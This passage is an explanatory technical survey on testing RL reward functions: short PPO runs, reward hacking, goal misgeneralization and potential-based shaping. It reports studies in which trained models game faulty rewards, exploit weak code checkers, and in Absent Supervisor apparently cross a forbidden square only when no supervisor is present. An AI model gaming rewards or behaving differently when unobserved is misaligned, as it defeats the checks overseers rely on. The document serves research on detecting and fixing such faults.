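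This hardly counts as reward hacking, because the models had no way to know what the reward was. They also did not know the task, which was part of the problem. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22, out of a possible 50. Good scores could also be accidental. In an environment where one square may switch the agent off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score for not avoiding that square, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an item to collect.

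Çağatan and Zhao obtained better evidence by training four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, further on the visible reward. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several attempts at the same task instead of using a critic. The table shows the two largest models' average scores before and after training. The scores after training are approximate, and the 14-billion-parameter runs stopped before fully converging.

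| Environment | Model size | Visible, before | Hidden, before | Visible, after | Hidden, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | 7 billion | −24 | −23 | 22 | 0 |
| Boat Race | 14 billion | −35 | −29 | 22 | 0 |
| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion | −50 | −56 | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion | −63 | −63 | 40 | 25 |

For the 7-billion model in Absent Supervisor, the figures after training come from two of the three seeds. The third made little progress.

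Training raised the hidden scores as well as the visible ones, since the untrained models could barely play. But the gap between the two, which was small or absent before training, grew. In Boat Race, all four models ended up stepping back and forth on one arrow square.

The paper argues that the models explored too little, settling on the first rewarding behaviour they found and never trying laps. For Boat Race, the reward is a better explanation. Episodes lasted 50 steps, and over that length perfect laps and perfect back-and-forth movement both earn 25. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24 with its laps, only about 2 more than the trained models earned without any. Even if the trained models had tried laps, they would have gained almost no reward by switching.

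In Absent Supervisor, a similar environment, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. A shortcut crosses a forbidden square. The agent loses 30 points for crossing it if a supervisor is present, as in half of the episodes, but the hidden task metric always subtracts the 30. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes a small version in which taking the shortcut without a supervisor earns 47 on the visible reward and 17 on the hidden metric.

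The best policy under the visible reward is to take the shortcut only when the supervisor is away, and the 14-billion model seems to have learned this. A model that always crossed the square would lose 15 per episode on average, so its visible reward could not exceed 35. The 14-billion model scored about 40, so it must usually have avoided the square when the supervisor was there. Its visible and hidden scores differed by 15, as one would expect if it crossed the square in every unsupervised episode. The untrained models in the first experiment had gaps of about the same size, but they took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there.

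Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit for individual steps instead of whole episodes, adding a prompt that encouraged exploration, showing the model ten past steps instead of two, and adding an entropy bonus. None of these changes prevented the exploits. An entropy bonus of 0.01 had no effect, and a bonus of 0.1 made the models produce nonsense. This is expected if the reward is faulty, because better training brings the policy closer to whatever the reward favours.

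Results were mixed on tasks where the visible and hidden rewards were the same. On a task that required finding a way around lava, the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models learned to reach the goal. On an island surrounded by water, most of the models learned to walk straight into the water, which ends the episode. Doing so after two steps gives a total reward of about -2, wandering for all 50 steps gives -50, and reaching the goal gives about 45. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal. The reward ranked the three outcomes correctly, so most of these runs failed because training got stuck on the second-best one.

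## How far a short run can be trusted

A short PPO run shows what one training setup did with a reward, but the designer wants to know what the reward favours. The run can therefore lead the designer to blame the reward for bad behaviour it didn't cause. Anyone who saw only the trained models' behaviour on the island task in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* would probably have made this mistake. A faulty reward can also produce decent behaviour if training stops before the fault has any effect.

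### Four environments with shortened runs

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* provides some of the best evidence for short runs. Its method trains a new policy after every change to the reward, so Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill saved time by cutting the number of PPO iterations and the batch size. They found that, in these shorter runs, training on the faulty reward still consistently led to reward hacking, and training on the true reward still gave the best achievable return or came within a standard deviation of it.

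| Environment | Steps per batch | Iterations | Total steps | Full-length episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato gridworld | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| COVID | 3,840 | 100 | 384,000 | 2,000 |
| Glucose | 10,000 | 150 | 1.5 million | about 260 |
| Traffic | 80,000 | 100 | 8 million | about 26,700 |

A run of 100,000 steps can be enough to expose a faulty reward in a gridworld. But Hatgis-Kessell and his co-authors chose run lengths at which the hacking still occurred, and they knew which hack to look for. A designer testing a new reward knows neither how long the run must be nor what to look for. The study also kept its networks fairly large, with four hidden layers of 512 units for the gridworld and traffic tasks. Pan and colleagues found that some faults in these environments do harm only once the network is big enough, so a designer who shrinks the network along with the run may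 miss them. Repeating a few runs with a wider policy network takes little extra compute and may reveal these faults.

The starting policy mattered too. In the traffic, COVID and glucose tasks, every run started from a reference policy that had learned to imitate human drivers, government decisions or a standard insulin controller, respectively. The gridworld's reference policy had already learned to water tomatoes in an easier layout, and policies that started from it did not hack the reward, so the runs had to start from random weights. Similarly, the Minecraft agent that started from human games made real tables. A designer who starts from a sensible policy should therefore repeat the test from random weights before deciding that the reward is safe.

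A run also doesn't show how performance would change with further training. On the glucose task, policies trained on a repaired reward did nearly as well as possible at the usual run length, then got worse when training continued for much longer. On the traffic and COVID tasks, performance stayed the same or improved with longer training. The obvious check is to continue one or two seeds for several times the planned length and measure the task metric at regular intervals.

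### The same rewards under different algorithms

Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward that works well in one training setup also works well in another. In their survey of 24 practitioners, 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error, which usually means testing it with a single setup.

Hungry Thirsty is a four-by-four or six-by-six grid with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls. On each step, the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step and stays thirsty until it drinks. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry.

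A reward here consists of four numbers, one each for when the agent is hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. The task metric would set them to 0, 0, 1 and 1. Designers may be tempted to raise the second number, since rewarding the agent for not being thirsty encourages it to drink, which it must do before it can eat.

In the first experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards using Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state. They ran each reward ten times for 2,000 episodes at several discount factors and learning rates. Neural-network agents took between 3 and 11 minutes each to train, so the comparison of algorithms used only 107 rewards, with ten runs of 5,000 episodes for each. All 107 came from experts and favoured the right behaviour in at least the easier layouts.

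They ranked the rewards by the task metric, summed over all of training, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The last column of the table converts tau into the approximate share of reward pairs that both rankings put in the same order.

| Setups compared | Rewards | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
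|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| PPO and Double DQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| A2C and Double DQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |
| Double DQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| Gamma of 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Gamma of 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Gamma of 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
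| Learning rate of 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |

Knowing which of two reward functions did better under PPO barely helps predict which would do better under Double DQN. Even under A2C, a close relative of PPO, the same reward function did better in only about 63 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Some rewards did well in one setup and failed in another. One reward gave −1 in every condition except "neither hungry nor thirsty", where it gave 0.1. Over 1,000 further runs, agents trained on it with a gamma of 0.8 were free of hunger for about 24 per cent of steps, compared with about 3 per cent at a gamma of 0.99. This may be because the agent has to learn values of up to about −100 at a gamma of 0.99 but only about −5 at 0.8, which takes far fewer updates.

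These correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat. With only ten runs per reward, chance affects every ranking, so even two rankings from the same algorithm with different seeds would not match perfectly. The most extreme difference between algorithms also shrank when the runs were repeated. One reward scored about 232,000 with Double DQN and 107 with A2C, out of a possible million. In 30 fresh runs of each, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large and statistically significant, but about half its original size, as expected after picking the most extreme case from many.

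The rankings also reflect the speed of learning as much as the final behaviour, because the score covers all of training. Short runs have the same bias, so the rankings are a fair model of them. If two rewards favour the same behaviour but PPO learns faster from one, a short run will make that one look better. This is useful to a designer who plans to keep using PPO at the same settings, but it does not show that the reward describes the task better.

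Running the leading candidates again with a different gamma, a different learning rate and, if possible, a second algorithm tests whether their ranking holds. If their order changes, the difference between them came mostly from training. The task metric is also worth including as a candidate, since it came first among the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C. Booth and colleagues suggest defining the reward twice, once as a statement of the task and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn, so that changing the setting never alters the task statement.

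### Experts and the easy layout

The same paper reports a study of 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, including 17 PhD students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. They could train as many agents as time allowed, which made this a small version of the reward experiments described here, and they tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. All but one used some kind of shaping, although the available algorithms could learn from the plain task metric.

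To check the 30 submitted rewards, Booth and colleagues used value iteration to compute the best policy under each expert's reward and gamma. They ran each policy for 100 episodes and compared its task metric with that of the best policy under the plain reward. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the rewards passed. Only 47 per cent also passed with food and water in opposite corners, so the other 53 per cent, or 16 rewards, failed to encode the task.

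One expert submitted the rewards −0.05, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. On the small grid, neighbouring corners can be as little as three steps apart and opposite corners as much as nine. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 per step. If it leaves for food three steps away, it has a 73 per cent chance of arriving before it becomes thirsty again. It then earns 1 per step for about ten steps before it has to go back. By a rough calculation, making the trip averages about 0.65 per step, which is better than staying. If the food is nine steps away, the chance of arriving in time is 39 per cent and the average falls to about 0.4, so the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat.

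A short run could easily have missed this. The study's software drew one layout at random for each new agent, and only 4 of the 12 possible layouts have food and water in opposite corners. If the fault appears only in those four, a single run misses it two times in three, and four runs with independently drawn layouts all miss it about 20 per cent of the time. More training in an easy layout would not help. The designer should deliberately run the hardest layouts, or apply value iteration to all of them.

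The study also found that 15 of 22 experts (68 per cent) had tried but not submitted a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues interpret this as overfitting the reward to the expert's own setup. They counted a reward as clearly better if the difference was 20,000 over 5,000 episodes, which is only four steps per episode. Because the threshold was so small and one algorithm was enough, the 68 per cent is less striking than it sounds. Some of the differences were huge, though. One expert dropped a reward that scored 138,092 under Double DQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

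### Hacks that appear late

A policy can exploit a fault only after coming across it, and for a rare behaviour this can take most of a short run. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured this delay in a small language model. The model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden bonus whenever a story contained a particular word. Each run had 100 steps with 128 responses per step.

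| Word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

If the runs had stopped after 20 steps, only the first three words would have looked like hacks. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7 per cent by step 100 and was still rising. The lowest frequencies are rough estimates, since they correspond to only one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories, but the general pattern is clear.

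Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is too rare for training to find. The experiment does not support a claim this strong, because the model must produce a behaviour at least once before training can reinforce it. A behaviour with a probability of one in a million has only about a 1.3 per cent chance of appearing in 12,800 responses. A run of a given length is therefore unlikely to find hacks below a certain probability, although that threshold falls as the run gets longer.

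The intended task also affects how soon a hack appears. In a second set of runs, the hidden word was "silver" and the model had to satisfy a list of writing rules, such as using no commas. The bonus stayed the same while the scoring of the rules changed. When a response scored on the rules only if it passed all of them, which the model hardly ever managed, half the responses contained "silver" after 38 steps. When the model could make steady progress on seven of the rules, this took 77 steps. Three other versions took 47, 51 and 58 steps. The proposed explanation is that differences on the intended task dominate the advantages while some responses do much better on it than others. If the task is too easy or too hard, those differences disappear and only the bonus separates one response from another.

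A short run in a small environment often ends while the policy is still improving at the intended task. If learning the task competes with learning a hack, the hack may not appear until that improvement stops. The run should therefore continue for some time after the training reward has levelled off.

Sometimes a hack doesn't appear even though the reward allows it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with deliberately faulty automatic checkers, covering 26 types of exploit, and with hints about the faults in the problem descriptions. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models on these problems and tried single attempts, repeated attempts with feedback, different mixtures of exploits and different settings. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the faulty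 checker's reward and a secure checker's reward grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed.

The models had some capacity to cheat. After further training on examples of 13 types of exploit, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model found about 35 per cent of 13 new types when told to look for them. Without that instruction, its rate was below 5 per cent. GPT-OSS 20B, a model from a different family, also reached about 35 per cent with the instruction, but still exploited about 25 per cent without it. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* mentions a 2026 experiment by Sid Black and colleagues in which Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models hacked consistently on programming-contest problems. The failure to find hacking in Qwen 3 is therefore better evidence about how that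 model behaves than about whether the checkers can be exploited.

In a follow-up, EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS 20B on worked examples of exploits and tested it on other types as training progressed. At the first checkpoint, about 10,000 attempts produced two exploits. Four types, mostly more complicated ones, did not appear until step 25 or later, but by step 228 the model used these four in about 44 per cent of attempts. The model was trained on examples rather than on a reward, so the timing may not carry over to PPO. Even so, finding no exploits while a policy is still changing is weak evidence that none will appear later.

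The researchers also tried to estimate the chance of an exploit before it became common. They started the model's reasoning with a few words that led towards cheating, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words by itself. Early in training, the estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too low, partly because most early exploits came from innocent reasoning that happened to produce cheating code, which the added words could not imitate. The trend in the estimates predicted which exploits would later become common, but the test was mainly whether the estimates could distinguish a model trained to cheat from models trained on other things.

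In a gridworld, the designer can check for a suspected exploit much more simply, by starting some training episodes right next to it. In the tomato environment, these episodes would start at the square with the bucket. If the policy learns to stay there, the reward function favours the exploit and the ordinary run had not found it yet. For exploits nobody suspects, the only remedies are more exploration and longer runs.

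### Settling on a mediocre behaviour

A run can also stop improving long before it reaches the behaviour that scores best. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why this happens in a simplified setting. The policy makes a single choice from a fixed list of outputs. It keeps a score, called a logit, for each output, and a higher logit means a higher probability. If the outputs have nothing in common, policy gradient training changes the logit z of output y at the rate

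$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(R(y) - \bar R\big)$$

where π(y) is the output's probability, R(y) is its reward and R̄ is the policy's current average reward. The bracket is the advantage. Because the advantage is multiplied by the probability, a common output with a fairly good reward can grow much faster than a rare one with the best reward.

Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1, and many equally rare poor ones have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82. The best output's logit grows at a rate of 0.001 × 1.82 = 0.0018, and the mediocre one's at 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.162, which is about 90 times as fast. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the best output becomes less likely at first. By the time the mediocre output has a probability of 0.999, the average reward is about 0.8, so the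 best output's advantage has shrunk from 1.82 to 0.2. If its probability has fallen to 0.0001, its logit now grows 90 times more slowly than at the start, and the training curve looks flat, as if learning had finished.

Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. Giving the mediocre output the lowest reward removes the delay. In the example, the average reward would start at about −1, and only the best output would have a positive advantage. So a policy can learn the best behaviour sooner from a reward that is wrong about a mediocre behaviour than from a correct reward.

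They use this to sort errors in a reward by their effect on training:

- **Harmful:** a bad output gets the highest reward, which leads to reward hacking. It can also do harm with a middling reward if it is common at the start, because the policy may get stuck on it.
- **Benign:** the output's reward is wrong but still below the policy's average at the start, so training usually moves away from it. An error on a very rare output is benign too, at least for a while.
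- **Beneficial:** a common but mediocre output gets too low a reward, which keeps the policy from settling on it.

The guarantee for rare outputs weakens quickly with training time. To keep the same accuracy, an output must be at least e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times rarer at the start for each extra unit of time in the formula. An error can therefore be harmless in a short run and serious in a long one, as Prime Intellect's word experiments also suggest.

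The flat part of the curve can mislead someone testing a reward in two ways. The policy may be stuck on mediocre behaviour when the intended behaviour would score highest, which makes a good reward look bad, as on the island task. It may also be doing the intended task clumsily because it hasn't found a hack that would score highest, and then a bad reward looks good.

Shang and colleagues also saw the effect in a small language model that had to follow two instructions at once. They compared a partial reward, which gave half the reward for each instruction followed, with an all-or-nothing reward, which gave the full reward only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model could end up learning only that one with the partial reward, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the instructions were similarly difficult, both rewards tended to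 work. There were exceptions, including cases where the model learned both instructions quickly with the partial reward but failed with the all-or-nothing reward.

The theory assumes exact gradients, a very simple policy and a single choice per episode, so it cannot predict how many PPO steps a plateau will last in a gridworld. PPO's normalised advantages and its clip would also change how fast the policy learns. But a flat curve still does not mean the policy has found what the reward favours. To check whether something better exists, the designer can script a behaviour and score it with the training reward, as in Ng's helicopter test. If nobody can write such a script, the designer can temporarily remove the reward for the behaviour the policy has settled on and train again. If the new policy earns more under the original reward, the first run had stalled.

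Judging a reward function without training anything works poorly when the score ignores the policy. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 learned reward functions and checked whether each function's accuracy at ranking answers predicted the improvement from training. Adjusting the accuracy for what each model was likely to produce usually improved the prediction, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A short run is better evidence than such a score because it includes the policy and the algorithm.

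### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Even a long run with a correct reward and excellent results may not show what the policy has learned. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. The coin is the only reward, and the program generates as many levels as the designer wants.

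Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this game with PPO until they reached the coin reliably, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, so the reward had not favoured either.

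An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate needs to be compared with a baseline. Langosco and colleagues measured how often their agents would have touched an invisible coin. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, and it got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the small difference could come from better survival. More training on the same kind of level therefore does not teach the agent to seek the coin.

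This failure differs from reward hacking, because the CoinRun agent earns nothing when it runs past the coin. The designer can therefore tell the two apart by scoring the strange episodes with the training reward. If their return is high, the reward is at fault. If it is low and the policy is otherwise competent, the likely cause is that the intended goal always occurred together with something else in the training levels. The Hungry Thirsty reward that worked only in neighbouring corners was itself at fault, because never eating scored best in the harder layout.

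Changing the training levels can confirm the diagnosis. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agents went for the moved coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which spreading the coins over the last 20 per cent of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The amount of variation needed depends on the task. In a maze where the cheese was first placed only in the top right corner, agents kept heading for that corner until training had placed the cheese over quite a large area.

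The changes also have to separate things that always occurred together in training. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, though the training reward was consistent with either colour or shape as the goal. In a third task, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good plan. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. A designer can look for such cases by listing what always accompanied the reward during training and building a few test levels in which each item on the list appears without the reward.

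The critic's predictions can't replace these tests, because they can suggest the wrong goal for the policy. In CoinRun, the predictions rose near the wall at the end of the level, and the coin made no clear difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it got that far, even though the critic gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall.

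## Revising the reward and training again

When a run exposes a faulty reward, the designer can change a number in it, for example by raising the finishing bonus on the track, and train again. But the new number may work for only one discount factor or one layout. Other methods revise the reward more systematically, or keep it and limit how far the policy can optimise it. Some of these methods remove the fault, while others only hide it. They also rely on some standard of good behaviour, which may itself be flawed.

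### Potential-based shaping

A shaping reward causes trouble when the agent can collect it again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known faults to the form of the bonus and proposed a safer one. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a rough estimate of how promising the state is. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is

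$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains potential when it enters a promising state and loses it again when it leaves. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is zero where the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

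The designer can replace the rabbit's +3 reward for each visit to B with a potential of 3 at B and zero at every other square. With gamma at 0.9, moving from A to B adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the reward, and leaving B in any direction subtracts 3. A lap from A to B and back adds 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0 to the discounted return.

| Behaviour from A | Return with no bonus | +3 for entering B | Potential of 3 in B |
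|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the carrot | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Pacing for ever | 0 | 15.8 | 0 |
| Into the hazard | −100 | −100 | −100 |

Klassen (2016) quotes a less artificial case in slides on the 1999 paper. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. If the reward had been based on a potential that rises towards the goal, the penalty for riding away would have cancelled the reward for riding towards it on each circle.

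*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that no other bonus based on single moves can guarantee that the best policy stays the same in every environment. The paper also warns that individual steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards. Positive entries in a log therefore don't prove a fault, and the designer has to check the discounted total for a whole episode.

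### Conditions for the guarantee

The potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a counterexample in which one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the ending with no reward gets the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. Setting both potentials to zero corrects this. Setting the last shaping reward to zero instead does not work, because the potential of the state just before the end then stays in the total.

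If the program treats a time limit as a true ending, the potential there must also be zero. If it instead bootstraps from the critic's prediction for the next state, the potential should keep its usual value, because an accurate critic's prediction already has the potential subtracted from it.

The formula must also use the same gamma as PPO. If the designer leaves gamma out and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the rabbit gains a small net reward on every lap, and pacing yields more than reaching the carrot once B's potential exceeds about 21. For training without discounting, Klassen adds the condition that every policy must eventually reach an end state.

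Reward clipping can break the cancellation. Suppose a loop raises the potential in three small steps and lowers it in one large one. A wrapper that replaces each reward with its sign would turn the four rewards into +1, +1, +1 and −1, for a net reward of 2 per lap before discounting.

Even when all these conditions hold, potential-based shaping only preserves the best policy for the reward it is added to, so it does not correct a faulty reward. It also cannot define a goal that consists of going around a loop. In Boat Race, for example, a potential cannot reward laps in the right direction, because the boat finishes each lap with the same potential it started with.

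### The same best policy can be harder to learn

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested potential-based shaping with PPO on two small navigation tasks. The agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through a single gap in a line of walls or lava, and it saw only a small area around itself. Reaching the goal earned a reward of at most 1. They ran ten seeds per condition for 3 million steps each.

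They compared two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest walkable path. Both were −1 at the start and rose to 0 at the goal. A third version gave the agent a bonus for each step that reduced the straight-line distance, with no penalty for moving away. The table shows the results on the lava task when the agent could see a seven-by-seven area.

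| Reward | Final success | Runs that never learned | Episodes ending in lava, first 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 76% | 1 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 3 of 10 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 0 of 10 | 28.9% |
| Plain progress bonus | 0% | 10 of 10 | 7.7% |

The plain bonus also failed in all ten runs on the task with walls. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including turns, and can return about 2.0 in total, more than the goal gives. The trained agents looped in almost every test episode. The straight-line potential used the same distances and did not have this problem, so the form of the bonus caused the failure.

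The shortest-path potential sped up learning on the lava task because it leads the agent through the gap, while a straight line often leads into the lava. Its advantage over the plain goal reward was only just statistically significant with a seven-by-seven view, but clearer with a five-by-five view. The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit with either view.

Both potentials led to more deaths early in training because of the zero-potential rule. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5. Stepping into lava ends the episode and raises the potential to zero, so the agent gains 0.5 at once, while the best step towards the goal gains about 0.12. Over a whole episode the shaping rewards for dying and for succeeding are equal, so dying is never the best policy. But a policy that has just started learning responds to the immediate gain. In a simulator the extra deaths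 only waste time, but on a real robot they could cause damage.

On the task with walls, three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential and a five-by-five view never learned to reach the goal, while all ten runs without shaping learned to reach it. The failed policies went round in loops until time ran out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a side effect of negative potentials, which, with gamma at 0.99, give an agent that stands still a reward of 1 per cent of the potential's size on every step. They added 1 to the potential of every state except the end states, which turned this small reward into a small penalty. Two of ten runs still failed, so the cause remains unknown.

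With PPO, the shaping rewards around a loop can also fail to cancel exactly early in training. While the critic is untrained, GAE in effect discounts by 0.9405 per step, so a loop between two states with potentials of 0 and 3 gains 2.97 − 0.9405 × 3 ≈ 0.15 instead of zero. This gain disappears as the critic learns.

In theory, the ideal potential is the best achievable return from each state. For the rabbit, this is 9 in A and 10 in B. Going from A to B then earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and taking the carrot earns 10 − 10 = 0. Going back from B to A earns 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9, so the rabbit needs to look only one step ahead to see that this is a mistake.

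*When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a potential of this kind with PPO in a simulated game between a broker and a trader whose mathematical solution is known. With five runs for each reward, shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14. Shaping also raised the standard deviation of the reward per step by about 75 per cent. Five runs are too few to rule out a useful gain, but even an ideal potential does not guarantee one.

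### Automated search with PPO inside

Potential-based shaping still needs a person to write the potential. Automated search uses a language model to write reward functions and PPO to test them. The approach goes back to Eureka, a 2023 system in which a language model writes a reward function as code, then uses the results of training on it to write a better version.

Jaswal and colleagues extended the idea to observations, and their gridworld results show why a search over rewards alone can fail. Their system, LIMEN, starts with a description of the task and the simulator's raw state. It then repeats a cycle:

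1. It picks an earlier program from an archive. The archive keeps programs of different sizes and complexity, so the search does not settle on one design too soon.
2. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrites the program. Its prompt includes the best programs so far and the error messages of recent failures.
3. PPO trains three seeds on the new observations and reward.
4. The average success rate decides how highly the archive ranks the program.

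For the gridworlds, each program first gets a short training run, and those that do not reach a success rate of 1 to 5 per cent are not trained further. This saves computation but can reject a reward that works well after a slow start.

A search of 30 programs cost between $3 and $11 in language-model fees and took one to three GPU hours for a gridworld, or six to seven for a robot. Jaswal and colleagues then retrained the best program on ten new seeds. On the hardest gridworld, which requires several steps in the right order across several rooms, searching for rewards and observations together achieved 85 per cent success, compared with 1 per cent for rewards alone. When a robot arm had to follow a moving target, the success rate was 45 per cent with the joint search and zero with a search over observations alone. These figures come from one search per task, and results from repeated searches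 varied more on the hardest gridworld than on the others.

The fresh seeds guard against an inflated score for the winning program. If all 30 programs had a true success rate of 50 per cent and individual seeds varied with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the best average over three seeds would be about 68 per cent by luck alone.

Retraining does not correct a flaw in the success measure. The search keeps whichever reward scores highest on that measure, so it can remove a fault only if the fault lowers the score. One of Jaswal and colleagues' tasks required a four-legged robot to survive random pushes for 500 steps while moving less than 10 centimetres on average. If the program counted a crouching robot as surviving, the search could favour a reward that taught the robot to crouch, even if the designer did not intend this. Similarly, a search that counted NetHack's Oracle task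 as solved whenever the program recorded a success would favour rewards that led to the hallucination trick.

Once the designer has used a success measure to choose the reward, that measure is no longer an independent test of the reward. The designer needs a second measure that the search never used, and should watch episodes from the winning policy. The search also tunes the reward to one set of PPO settings, so it carries the risk of overfitting that Booth and colleagues found.

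Rewards written by a language model do not necessarily have the form that protects against loops. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that this applies to its own generated rewards, and notes that even a one-time milestone bonus can change which behaviour is best.

Letting the model supply only the potential is safer. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images to judge how close a state is to the goal. If the model is wrong, learning may slow down, but the best policy stays the same. The potential can change during training as long as the shaping formula and the end condition still hold. The approach works only if the designer already has a correct reward for reaching the goal.

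### Repairing a reward from preferences

Sometimes the designer can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the faulty reward and learns a correction to it from comparisons between episodes:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The correction g is a neural network whose output starts at zero. In each round, PPO trains a policy on the corrected reward. The program pairs episodes from this policy with episodes from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations, and collects a judgement of which episode in each pair is better. It then fits g to all the judgements so far.

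The fit assumes that a person prefers episode 1 to episode 2 with a probability that depends on the difference between their returns:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_1-G_2)}}$$

With the rabbit's original +3 bonus, the carrot episode returns 12 and pacing returns about 15.8, so the formula predicts only a 2 per cent chance that a person would prefer the carrot episode. If the person does prefer it, the correction could raise its return or lower that of pacing. Hatgis-Kessell and his co-authors add a penalty for changing the reward of the preferred episode, so the correction mostly lowers the reward for pacing. Subtracting about 1.26 from the reward for each move from B back to A would raise the predicted chance of preferring the carrot episode to 90 per cent and make going straight to the carrot the best policy.

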